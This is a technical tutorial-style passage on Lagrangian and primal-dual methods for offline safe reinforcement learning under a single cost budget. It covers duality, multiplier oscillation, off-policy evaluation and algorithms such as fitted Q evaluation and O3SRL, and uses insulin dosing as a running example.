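# Lagrangian Methods for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Single Cost Budget, and Their Limits

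## The constrained problem and learning from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions that collect as much reward as possible. In offline safe reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a log of earlier decisions, and the behaviour it learns must keep some measure of harm under a limit. Lagrangian methods are a popular way to meet that limit. They subtract a penalty for harm from the reward during training.

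Programs of this kind usually learn by trial and error, which is unacceptable in some settings. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses medical treatment as an example. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained system treat a patient, and they would not allow a half-trained one to do so. Hospitals do, however, hold treatment histories, which record what the physician saw and did and what happened next. Similarly, a car can't be allowed to learn by crashing, but recordings of human drivers are plentiful.

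Insulin dosing on a hospital ward illustrates the problem. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which harms the patient over time, while too much drives it dangerously low, which can kill within hours. The goal is to learn a better dosing rule from the ward's records of several thousand past stays.

### Reward, cost and budget

The *state* is the information available about the patient at a given hour: glucose readings, meals and earlier doses. The *action* is the next dose. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action, the patient moves to a new state, with probabilities that nobody knows exactly, and a reward and a cost are added to the log. The reward might be 1 for an hour with glucose in the target range. The cost is a non-negative number that records harm or rule-breaking, here 1 for an hour of dangerously low glucose and 0 otherwise.

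A whole stay is an *episode*, and its record is a *trajectory* τ. The rewards along a trajectory add up to its *return* R(τ), and the costs add up to its total cost C(τ).

A problem with these parts is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and "constrained" refers to the limit on cost. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the task in what has become the standard form. In slightly shorter notation it reads:

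$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{such that}\quad J_C(\pi)\le\kappa$$

Here J_R(π) is the expected return, the average of R(τ) over the episodes policy π would produce, and J_C(π) is the expected total cost, the average of C(τ) over the same episodes. The limit κ is the *budget*, the highest expected total cost the policy may have. A policy that stays within the budget is *feasible*. The learner must find the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

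Safe reinforcement learning took this formulation from Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which studies engineering systems where a single controller minimises one cost, such as delay, subject to inequality constraints on other costs. The publisher Routledge's chapter list for the book includes both linear programming and a Lagrangian approach to such problems.

The meaning of κ depends on whether a paper discounts costs. Liu and colleagues sum costs without discounting, so a budget of 2 on the ward means two dangerous hours per stay. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a dangerous hour at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the total. A budget of 2 then limits late harm less strictly than early harm, and a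 budget set under one convention has to be converted before it is used under the other.

The budget limits the average cost over episodes but does not cap the cost of any single episode. Suppose κ = 2 and a dosing policy gives nineteen patients no dangerous hours and the twentieth patient forty. The average is exactly 2, so the policy is feasible. Since costs cannot be negative, the budget does ensure that at most one stay in twenty reaches forty dangerous hours.

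Other formulations are stricter. Geibel, in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, distinguishes a constraint on the expected total from a limit on the probability that an individual episode breaks the constraint. With the second, a hospital could require that no more than one stay in a thousand exceed a given number of dangerous hours. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires an expected cost of exactly zero. When costs are non-negative, this means that good episodes cannot offset a bad one. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, object that an expected-cost limit bounds violations in aggregate but does not address them at individual states. They work instead with the set of states from which some policy can avoid every future violation.

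These objections seem right for irreversible harms. An average budget makes more sense where harm accumulates and small amounts are tolerable, as with energy use, wear on a machine or minor side effects. Lagrangian methods were built to solve problems with this kind of budget.

### Why a fixed log misleads a learner

In ordinary, *online* reinforcement learning, the program acts, observes the result, adjusts its policy and acts again. Keswani and colleagues point out that this exploration inherently risks violating the safety constraint during training. Offline learning removes that risk because the program trains on a dataset collected once, beforehand, without interacting with the environment, and the policy first acts after training is over.

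The policy that produced the log is called the *behaviour policy*, written π_β. On the ward, it is a blend of many physicians' habits, and nobody has a formula for it. A learner that copied it would do about as well as the physicians did. To do better, the learner must sometimes choose differently, which raises questions the log does not answer directly, such as what would have happened if this patient had received six units instead of four. Levine and colleagues regard these "what if" questions as the core of the problem. Most machine learning assumes that the data a model is used on will resemble its training data, but here the goal is to act differently from the policy that produced the training data.

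That mismatch is *distribution shift*. Levine and colleagues show how bad it can get with a result from work on imitation learning. Suppose the log labels the best action in every recorded state, and a program learns to copy those labels with an error rate of ε on states like the recorded ones. One mistake can carry it into an unfamiliar state, where the error rate no longer applies and further mistakes follow. Over an episode of H steps, the best guaranteed bound on the number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the program can also collect labels in the states that its own policy reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the second bound is about one mistake, while the first is about 100, which is useless because the episode has only 100 steps. These are worst cases, and on many tasks the program would make fewer mistakes.

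Reinforcement learning has a further trouble of its own, which comes from the way it estimates long-run consequences. Most methods train a *critic*, a function Q(s, a) that predicts the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Nobody has to wait for the end of an episode to train one. The value of an action now should equal the reward it brings at once plus the (discounted) value of whatever the policy does next. The *Bellman update* moves the critic's prediction towards that sum:

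$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

Here s′ is the next state in the log and a′ is the action the current policy would take there. Repeating the update over the whole dataset passes information about late rewards back to early decisions. A *cost critic* uses the same update, with the cost c in place of the reward r, to predict total future cost.

The state s′ comes from the log, but the action a′ comes from the policy being trained, which may choose a dose that no physician ever gave in that state. The critic has no data on such an *out-of-distribution action*, so it extrapolates, overestimating the value of some actions and underestimating others. Training pushes the policy towards the actions with the highest predicted values, and so towards those the critic overestimates. These inflated values then enter the next round of Bellman updates as targets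 and spread to earlier states. An offline learner can't correct the critic by trying the overrated dose and observing the result, as an online learner would.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named this failure "extrapolation error". Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows it on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A standard algorithm trained on a fixed log improved at first, but its actual return fell sharply as training went on. More data did not generally prevent the fall, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when the data came from a single behaviour policy, even the methods then available for fixed datasets failed to outperform that policy.

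Two remedies have since become common. One keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, for instance by capping the distance between their action probabilities. The critic then rarely has to estimate the value of an action absent from the data. But a policy kept close to that of mediocre physicians will itself be fairly mediocre. The measure of closeness also matters. If the logged doses were chosen at random, every dose appears in the log, so none is out of distribution. Requiring the new policy to match the log's probabilities would still force it to dose almost at random. Levine and colleagues therefore see more promise in rules that forbid only actions absent from the data and leave the policy free to concentrate on the best of the others.

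The other remedy is *pessimism*, which means assuming the worse value where data is sparse. A learner can train several critics, whose estimates tend to be similar where data is dense and differ where it is sparse, and subtract a multiple of this difference from the predicted reward. It can also penalise high values for unseen actions while training the critic.

Because a higher cost is worse, pessimism about cost means using the higher estimate. Keswani and colleagues train two reward critics and use the lower prediction. They also train two hazard critics, which predict the worst future violation instead of the total cost, and use the higher prediction. They warn that searching over all possible actions for the least hazardous one makes the predicted hazard too low. This is the overvaluation problem with the sign reversed, because the search finds the dose whose danger the critic has most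 underestimated.

### Checking a limit without running the policy

Someone who trains a policy online can check whether it meets the budget by running it for a few hundred episodes and averaging the cost. Offline training doesn't allow this before deployment, so it relies on *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data collected by other policies to estimate how a policy would perform.

The most direct version reweights the log. If the new policy would have produced a recorded stay three times as often as the physicians did, that stay counts three times. The weight is the probability of the stay under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The patient's physiology is the same under either policy, so it cancels and only the action probabilities remain. The weight is therefore calculated by dividing the new policy's probability of each recorded dose by the behaviour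 policy's, then multiplying these ratios across every decision in the stay. The estimate is correct on average if the behaviour probabilities are the true ones and the log covers everything the new policy might do, but multiplying the ratios causes a problem.

Suppose a stay has twenty decisions between a lower and a higher dose. The physicians chose the higher dose 60% of the time, and the new policy chooses it 90% of the time. About 12% of stays under the new policy will use only the higher dose, compared with roughly one in 27,000 recorded stays. If glucose crashes in those stays, a log of 5,000 stays has about a five in six chance of containing no examples, in which case the estimated cost of these crashes will be zero. If the log contains one example, its weight is over 3,000, and the estimate is more than five times too high. If the new policy had chosen the higher dose 65% of the time,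 no stay would have had a weight above 5. The error grows as the new policy departs further from the physicians' choices, and it grows faster in longer episodes.

One can avoid the product of ratios by training a cost critic for the new policy on the log and averaging its predictions over the states in which patients arrive. But the critic's targets depend on actions that the new policy would take and the physicians did not, so the extrapolation problem returns. Chemingui and colleagues describe off-policy evaluation in general as highly unstable and typically subject to estimation error.

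Learning offline and respecting a cost limit are harder together than apart. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the difficulty of achieving high return and strict safety at once to distribution shift and limited coverage. Overestimating return produces a disappointing policy, but underestimating cost produces one that appears feasible and then exceeds its budget on real patients. Searching for high reward also makes this second error more likely than chance alone would, because among policies whose estimated cost is just under κ, those that got there through an underestimate tend to be riskier and earn more reward.

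The budget may also conflict with the first remedy. If the recorded stays average five dangerous hours and κ is 2, no policy that closely matches the physicians overall can be feasible. The learner has to move away from them, towards the safer parts of the log, and the fewer such stays the log contains, the less reliable the cost estimate becomes. A one-hour error in that estimate also matters much more when κ is 2 than when it is 20. Pessimism about cost gives some protection, but too much rejects safe policies, and the learner may end up giving hardly any insulin.

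Even a final check before deployment would be hard under these conditions. Lagrangian methods need the cost estimate much earlier, during training, to decide whether to raise or lower the multiplier, which is the weight on cost.

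## How a multiplier turns a budget into a price

A multiplier is easiest to understand when every policy's expected return and cost are known exactly, as in this example with two policies. Policy A is aggressive, with an expected return of 10 and an expected cost of 20. Policy B is cautious, with an expected return of 4 and an expected cost of 0. The budget κ is 5, so A exceeds it by 15 and B uses none of it.

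Lagrangian methods replace the hard limit with a charge for cost. They work with a function called the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-\kappa\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The multiplier λ sets how much return one unit of cost is worth. The Lagrangian subtracts λ from a policy's return for every unit of cost above the budget κ and adds λ for every unit below it.

### From one hard problem to many easy ones

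For a fixed policy π, we minimise L over λ. If the policy is over budget, L falls without limit as λ rises. If the policy is within budget, the minimum is at λ = 0, where L equals the return. Maximising this minimum over π therefore solves the original problem, because it selects the feasible policy with the highest return.

That restatement alone makes nothing easier. The benefit comes from swapping the order, so that the maximisation over policies is on the inside:

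$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ d(\lambda),\qquad d(\lambda)=\max_{\pi}L(\pi,\lambda)$$

With λ fixed, the term λκ is the same for every policy, so the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step, and any standard algorithm can attempt it. The outer problem, called the *dual problem*, is convex and has one unknown per constraint. With a single budget, it is the minimization of a convex function of one variable, λ.

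In the example, A scores 10 − 15λ and B scores 4 + 5λ:

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Better policy | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | A | 20 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 5 | A | 20 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | tie | 20 or 0 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | B | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 9 | B | 0 |

The higher score in each row is d(λ), which reaches its minimum of 5.5 at λ* = 0.3. A's return is 6 higher than B's and its cost is 20 higher, so at a price of 0.3 per unit of cost, the extra return equals the penalty for the extra cost.

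A feasible policy's score is its return plus a nonnegative credit, so its return is at most d(λ) for every λ. The dual problem finds the lowest of these upper bounds, which here is 5.5. This does not yet show whether any policy reaches that bound.

### When the ceiling is exact

If A and B are the only choices, B is the only feasible policy, and it returns 4. This is 1.5 less than the dual optimum, and the difference is called the *duality gap*.

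A *mixture policy* closes the gap between the best achievable return and the lowest ceiling. At the start of each episode, it picks A with probability p and B otherwise, then follows that choice to the end. Its expected cost is 20p and its expected return is 4 + 6p. The budget allows p up to 1/4, which gives a return of 5.5. *Strong duality* holds when there is no gap.

Without mixing, the best return is 4 for every budget κ below 20 and 10 for every budget from 20 up. With mixing, it follows the straight line 4 + 0.3κ up to a budget of 20 and stays at 10 after that. The dual problem always gives the best return with mixing, so it overestimates the best return without mixing wherever the two differ. The slope of the line is λ*. Along it, one more unit of budget raises the best return by 0.3, so λ* is a price in the economist's sense.

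With a budget of 25, A alone would be feasible, extra budget would buy nothing and λ* would be 0. The general rule is *complementary slackness*:

$$\lambda^{*}\,\bigl(J_C(\pi^{*})-\kappa\bigr)=0$$

Either the best policy π* spends the budget exactly, or the price is zero.

The best-known general result is in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019). Expected return is not a concave function of the policy, and problems without that property often have a duality gap, but the paper proves that CMDPs have none under certain assumptions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and the maximisation must range over all stochastic policies, meaning every way of assigning probabilities to actions in each state. *Slater's condition* must also hold, which means that some policy must have a cost strictly below the limit. In the example, B's cost is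 5 units below it.

The proof describes a policy by its *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. Expected return and expected cost are weighted sums of these shares, so they are linear in the occupancy measure, though not in the policy. Averaging the occupancy measures of two policies gives the occupancy measure of some policy whose return and cost are the corresponding averages. The graph of best return against budget therefore never falls below the straight line between any two of its points, and the gap is zero.

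Slater's condition also limits how high the price λ* can go. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a policy is ξ units under budget, λ* is at most the gap between the best feasible return and that policy's return, divided by ξ. For B this bound is (5.5 − 4)/5 = 0.3, which equals λ*. An algorithm can therefore search a bounded range of λ, as long as the range includes λ*. If λ were capped at 0.2, the algorithm would always choose A and the cost would stay at 20.

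Chemingui and colleagues justify a bounded range for λ by arguing that whenever λ* is positive, λ = 1 also solves the dual problem. This fails in the example, where the ceiling at λ = 1 is 9 instead of 5.5 and the best response is B alone. They show that the quarter mixture has the same score at every λ, but not that it remains the best response.

A budget of zero can never satisfy Slater's condition when costs are non-negative, because no policy can have a cost below zero. Suppose the available policies span a continuous range of costs, and a policy with cost c has a return of 4 + √c. With κ = 0, the best feasible return is 4. The Lagrangian upper bound on this return is 4 + 1/(4λ), which approaches 4 only as λ goes to infinity, so no finite multiplier is correct. With a small positive budget, λ* is finite but large. It is 5 when κ is 0.01, compared with about 0.22 when κ is 5.

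Neural networks can't represent every stochastic policy, so Paternain and colleagues proved a second theorem for parameterized policies. The gap is then at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the network's largest error, in any state, in matching the desired action probabilities. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, and the bound also grows with the multiplier. They tested this on a small grid with a safe bridge and a shorter unsafe one, and found that cruder policy representations produced larger gaps.

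They also concede that most networks in the literature output only the mean of the action distribution, and sometimes its variance. This seems important for this method. If the best policy sometimes gives a high dose and sometimes a low one, a bell curve centred between them will mostly give a middle dose, which may not have the average return and average cost of the two.

Considering only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, can lower the best achievable reward. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, counting only rewards from the first step. Moving from left to right earns 1 on the main reward but −1 on a second reward, whose expected value must not fall below 0. Staying on the left earns 0 on both, and starting on the right earns 1 on both. If three quarters of episodes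 start on the left, the best deterministic policy that meets the constraint stays on the left and earns an average main reward of 0.25. A policy that moves from left to right a third of the time meets the constraint exactly and earns 0.5.

If only half the episodes start on the left, always moving right becomes feasible. The best policy in a constrained problem therefore depends on where episodes start, whereas an unconstrained problem has one policy that is best from every state. If a hospital's mix of patients changes, its old policy may exceed the budget, even if every patient responds to insulin as before.

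The same post proves that deciding whether a deterministic policy exists that satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. It also explains that people still want deterministic policies because randomised decisions are harder to account for and explain. The theory works best with randomised policies, but users are less likely to accept them. Ward staff, for example, would have trouble defending a randomly chosen dose.

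### Why the right price doesn't pick out the right policy

Even when strong duality holds, finding λ* and then solving the ordinary problem with reward r − λ*c may not produce a policy that meets the budget. In the example, A and B tie at λ* = 0.3, and so does every mixture of them, including mixtures that exceed the budget. Just above 0.3 the best response is B, with a cost of 0, and just below it is A, with a cost of 20. No fixed λ therefore gives a deterministic best response with a cost of 5.

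*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument that such ties should be common, even with more than two policies. With the multiplier fixed at λ*, the problem is an ordinary unconstrained one, so it has a deterministic optimal policy. A constrained problem often has only randomised optimal policies. Since these are always among the best responses at λ*, in those cases they tie with a deterministic policy that does not solve the constrained problem.

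The paper's example is an agent that patrols three regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of the first two and as much of the rest as possible in the third, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. If the multipliers on the first two regions are both below 1, the agent's best response is to spend half its time in the third region, which leaves too little time to meet both requirements. If either multiplier is above 1, the agent stays in one region permanently. When both equal 1, every policy is optimal, so the correct multipliers don't determine how the agent should patrol.

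Ding and colleagues call this mistake by an existing name, the "scalarization fallacy". In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) place constrained problems in a wider class of goals that no reward function fixed over time can express.

The same 2020 blog post makes a comparison with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice does equally well with any strategy. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and beat her. Her only secure strategy is the one that still does well after Bob adjusts. The policy corresponds to Alice and the multiplier to Bob. A policy solves the constrained problem if it is a best response to λ* and no change in λ would lower its score. A fails this test because a higher λ lowers its score, and B fails because a lower λ does. The quarter mixture passes because it scores 5.5 at every λ.

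### Running the update

Since nobody knows λ* in advance, algorithms adjust λ as they go. After each change to the policy, they compare its cost with the budget:

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-\kappa)\bigr)$$

λ rises when the policy's cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below it, but never drops below zero. The step size η controls how strongly λ responds to the difference.

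Suppose that η = 0.01, λ starts at exactly 0.30, and training chooses A whenever the two policies tie. A exceeds the budget by 15, so λ rises to 0.45. B is now the better policy and underspends by 5, so λ falls to 0.40, then 0.35, then back to 0.30, where the cycle repeats. Training therefore selects A once in every four steps. Over a full cycle, the average cost is 5, exactly the budget, and the average return is 5.5, exactly the best achievable within it. But each step uses either A, which costs four times the budget, or B, which gives up 1.5 of the achievable return.

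The average comes out right because λ is a running total of past overspending. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(J_C(\pi_t)-\kappa\bigr)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_{\text{end}}-\lambda_{\text{start}}}{\eta\,T}$$

If λ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. The inequality gives no guarantee for any single π_t.

With a smaller step size of η = 0.001, λ moves only between 0.300 and 0.315, so it has nearly converged. However, the chosen policy still switches between A and B, and its cost still jumps between 20 and 0.

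Solving the inner problem from scratch for each λ takes a lot of compute, so most implementations use *primal-dual training*, which alternates small changes to the policy with small changes to λ. As a result, the policy lags behind λ. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran this method on the patrol task for 400,000 rounds. Around round 382,000, one multiplier passed the value at which the agent should change regions, but the policy didn't switch until around round 390,000. The multiplier kept climbing in the meantime, and the temporary violation was larger than when the policy responded at once.

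Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed similar swings with simulated robots, where the multiplier peaked a quarter of a cycle after the cost. They warn that λ can drift away from λ* even if it starts there, and propose an update that also responds to how fast the cost is changing.

### The average policy and the last one

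Most guarantees for primal-dual training apply to the mixture of all the policies produced during training. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard result that, after enough steps, drawing a policy uniformly from the whole sequence gives a return and a cost within any chosen error of the ideal. But people normally keep only the final policy, called the *last iterate*. In the two-policy cycle, someone who stops at a random moment keeps the overcautious policy B with probability 3/4 and the dangerous policy A with probability 1/4.

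Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) criticise the Lagrangian method in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* because it doesn't guarantee the safety of intermediate policies produced during training. An offline learner never runs those policies, so its risk lies in the one that someone eventually deploys.

One could deploy the mixture itself. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019), an early method for fixed datasets, enlarges the set of policies to include all mixtures, so that strong duality applies, and returns the average of its best responses. Chemingui and colleagues' general algorithm also returns an average. But a long run produces thousands of networks, and deploying the mixture requires storing them all. Averaging their weights into one network isn't a substitute, because the resulting network doesn't generally behave like the average of the policies.

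How often the policy is drawn also matters. If a ward draws a policy for each patient, its average cost over a thousand patients will be close to 5. If it draws once and uses that policy for everyone, there is a one in four chance that the whole ward averages 20. Both procedures satisfy the constraint because their expected cost is 5. Even with a fresh draw for each patient, a quarter of episodes follow A, and their average cost is four times the budget.

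A single policy can replace the mixture. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) average the occupancy measures from all their training episodes and derive the policy that has this average. In each state, that policy takes each action in the same proportion as the mixture does. Suppose A reaches some state 8 times per episode, B reaches it twice, and they take different actions there. If the mixture uses A for a quarter of episodes and B for the rest, A accounts for 2 expected visits per episode and B for 1.5, so the single policy takes A's action 57% of the time.

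The single policy has the same expected return and cost as the mixture, but its individual episodes can look very different. Suppose an episode has twenty identical decisions, and A's action costs 1 while B's costs nothing. The mixture has a total cost of 20 in a quarter of episodes and 0 in the rest. The single policy takes A's action with probability 1/4 at every decision, so its total cost is usually between 3 and 7 and exceeds 10 in only about 0.4% of episodes. Most people would call the single policy much safer, but a budget on expected cost does not distinguish the two. Finding the single policy requires knowing how often each policy reaches each state, which can only be estimated imperfectly from a fixed log.

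Calvo-Fullana and colleagues suggest continuing to update the multiplier after deployment. They train one policy that takes λ as an extra input, then adjust λ according to the costs that occur. Under their assumptions, the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability one. On the ward, this would mean treating one patient aggressively and the next three cautiously to compensate, which would be hard to justify to any of these patients.

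The remaining option is to make the last policy itself converge. Lu and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both do this by adding a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. The best response then changes smoothly with λ instead of jumping. Give the choice between A and B a bonus of τ times its entropy, and the best response picks A with probability

$$p(\lambda)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(20\lambda-6)/\tau}}$$

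With τ = 1, η = 0.01 and λ starting at 0.30, the expected cost falls from 10 to 5.4, then to 5.1, and settles at 5. The multiplier settles near 0.355, where a single randomised policy picks A a quarter of the time. Lu and colleagues show the same contrast on a problem with one decision and two actions, where a standard primal-dual method oscillates while theirs converges to the best return without violating the constraint.

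If there were more policies to choose from, the bonus would also put probability on poor ones, so τ has to be small for the result to be near-optimal. But a small τ brings back the jump. At τ = 0.1 with the same step size, the expected cost alternates between about 10 and 0. Smaller steps restore convergence but slow training.

In the fastest single-loop version that Lu and colleagues analyse, the work needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error takes about eleven times as much work. For the entropy method of Ding and colleagues, the work grows roughly as 1/ε^6, so halving the error takes about sixty-four times as much. These are proven upper bounds, and actual runs may need far less. Ding and colleagues also have a faster method without the entropy bonus, but Lu and colleagues object that its rate depends on constants that could be arbitrarily large.

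Ding and colleagues add that training against a slightly tighter budget can remove the remaining violation from the last policy. That would make their method attractive for safety, but the basic versions of these algorithms update λ using the policy's true expected cost, which an offline learner can only estimate.

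## Alternating an offline learner with a multiplier update

One can read primal-dual training as a repeated game in which a policy player picks π to raise the Lagrangian L(π, λ) and a multiplier player picks λ to lower it. When the only data is a fixed log, the policy player's task in each round is ordinary offline reinforcement learning, for which many algorithms exist. The multiplier player solves a problem in *online learning*, the theory of making a series of decisions when each payoff is revealed only afterward. "Online" here means only that the decisions are sequential, and it does not require interaction with a patient or a robot.

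Online learning judges a series of decisions by its *regret*. For the multiplier player, this is the amount by which its total over T rounds exceeds the total that the best single λ, picked in hindsight, would have given:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(\pi_t,\lambda_t)-\min_{\lambda}\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(\pi_t,\lambda)$$

A rule is *no-regret* if R_T/T goes to zero as T grows. In the two-policy cycle with a step size of 0.01, the Lagrangian averages 5.875 over the four steps. The average cost of the policies in the cycle equals the budget, so any fixed λ would have given 5.5, and the average regret is 0.375. With a step size of 0.001, it is 0.0375. The additive update is therefore a no-regret rule if the step size shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows.

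Suppose the multiplier follows such a rule and each π_t is a best response to λ_t. Let λ̄ be the average of the multipliers. Because L is linear in λ, any policy's score at λ̄ is the average of its scores at the individual λ_t. No policy scores higher than π_t at λ_t, and the total score of the π_t at their own multipliers exceeds their total score at λ̄ by at most the regret R_T. So no policy beats the mixture of the π_t at λ̄ by more than R_T/T. A similar argument shows that no other λ lowers the mixture's score by more than R_T/T, so the mixture and λ̄ form an approximate equilibrium.

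### Fitted Q iteration and fitted Q evaluation

In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, Le, Voloshin and Yue turned this game into an algorithm for fixed logs. Their policy player uses *fitted Q iteration*, which reduces reinforcement learning to a series of regressions. It starts with an arbitrary critic Q₀ and computes a target for every transition in the log:

$$y=r-\lambda c+\gamma\max_{a}Q_{k-1}(s',a)$$

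Least-squares regression then fits the next critic, Q_k, to these targets. After enough repetitions, the policy is to take the action with the highest predicted value in each state. (The paper minimises a main cost instead of maximising a reward, so its signs are reversed.)

The multiplier player needs to know how much the new policy costs. For this, Le and colleagues introduced *fitted Q evaluation*, which trains a cost critic for that policy by the same kind of regression, with the target

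$$y=c+\gamma\,Q_{k-1}(s',\pi(s'))$$

Averaging the final critic over the starting states estimates J_C(π). A second run with r in place of c estimates the return.

A round of the full algorithm goes as follows:

1. Train π_t by fitted Q iteration on r − λ_t c.
2. Estimate its return and cost by fitted Q evaluation, and average them with those of earlier rounds. These averages are the estimated return and cost of the mixture so far.
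3. Train another policy at the average multiplier and evaluate it too. This shows how much either player could still gain by deviating from the averages. If the total is below a tolerance ω, stop and return the mixture.
4. Otherwise, update λ and start the next round.

The update is *exponentiated gradient*, which keeps λ between zero and a cap, λ_max. With one budget, it multiplies the ratio λ/(λ_max − λ) by e^{ηz}, where z is the estimated amount by which the policy exceeds the budget. With m budgets, its regret grows as the square root of log m, compared with the square root of m for the additive update. The preprint and the conference version both print a minus sign in the exponent, which would lower λ after a policy exceeds the budget. This looks like a misprint, because the multiplier player's objective requires a plus.

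### What the guarantee depends on

The number of rounds needed to bring the gap below ω is at most proportional to λ_max²/ω², so halving the tolerance or doubling the cap takes four times as many rounds. For the cost of the returned mixture π̂, a lemma in the paper's appendix and its bound on evaluation error together give

$$J_C(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \kappa+\frac{2(\bar R+\omega)}{\lambda_{\max}}+\text{(error of fitted Q evaluation)}$$

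where R̄ bounds the size of the main objective. The middle term comes from the cap. The Lagrangian charges at most λ_max per unit of overspending, so a policy that earns enough extra reward can still come out ahead while over budget. (The main theorem, as printed, has a larger quantity in place of R̄ that grows with the cap, so its middle term never vanishes. The lemma doesn't have this problem.) A higher cap shrinks the middle term, but the amount of data that the theorem requires grows roughly as the fourth power of the cap.

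The evaluation error depends on how well the log covers the states and actions that policies might reach. Le and colleagues measure this with a *concentration coefficient*, based on the largest ratio between how often any sequence of policies, good or bad, would reach a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the log. If some possible dose never appears in the ward's records, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. This condition is strong, but the algorithm needs something like it because fitted Q iteration maximises over all actions, including those absent from the log, and does not use pessimism to limit overestimates.

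The constants are also very large. The error in the cost bound includes a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)^{3/2}, which is 1,000 when γ = 0.99, and the corresponding factor for the return is over a million. The theorem therefore shows what the error depends on, but its bounds are too loose to certify a dosing policy.

### A frozen lake and a racetrack

The first experiment used FrozenLake, an 8×8 grid with a goal and several holes. The log had 5,000 episodes and, according to the appendix, 95% of its actions were random, which gives unusually good coverage. Stepping into a hole cost 1, and the budget was 0.1, about three quarters of the behaviour policy's cost. The learned policy stayed within the budget and eventually matched an online learner trained without a constraint. But falling into a hole ends the episode before the agent reaches the goal, so a policy that only pursued the goal would avoid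 holes anyway. The experiment therefore checks that the algorithm works, but provides little evidence about how it trades reward against cost.

The second experiment, on a simulated racetrack, was harder. The state was a stack of 96×96-pixel images, there were twelve actions, and the log contained about 94,000 transitions. One constraint limited braking and the other limited distance from the centre of the lane, each to about 75% of an unconstrained online driver's level. Fast driving conflicts with both constraints. The mixture broke the braking limit in the first few rounds, then met both limits while performing comparably to the unconstrained driver on the main objective.

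Le and colleagues also tried fixing the multipliers in advance, searching a grid of values with two offline learners. Only about 10% of the resulting policies met both limits. Costs were sensitive to small changes in λ, as one would expect if the best response jumps from one policy to another.

The racetrack experiment also tested fitted Q evaluation. Logged episodes ran to as many as 469 steps, and the evaluated policy was deterministic. Reweighting gives a logged episode zero weight if any of its actions differs from the policy's choice, so this method typically estimated the cost as zero. Fitted Q evaluation was much more accurate on the racetrack and about as good as the best alternatives on FrozenLake.

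### O3SRL

Chemingui and colleagues keep the game but simplify what happens in each round. Their method, O3SRL, appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It gives every recorded transition a new reward:

$$r'=r-\lambda\,\bigl(c-(1-\gamma)\kappa\bigr)$$

The term (1 − γ)κ spreads the budget evenly over time, since its discounted sum over an endless episode is κ. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 5, it is 0.05 per step, so a step without cost earns a credit of 0.05λ. The expected discounted sum of r′ then equals the Lagrangian. But in tasks where some policies end the episode early, the credit also favours policies that prolong it.

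Relabelling needs no new data because the log records r and c separately. Any offline learner can train on the relabelled log with whatever pessimism or closeness to the behaviour policy it normally uses, which is an advantage over plain fitted Q iteration. A no-regret rule then updates λ, and after T rounds the algorithm returns the average policy and multiplier.

Theorem 1 states that this pair is an approximate equilibrium. Neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, where

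$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\text{offline}}(n)+\frac{R_T}{T}$$

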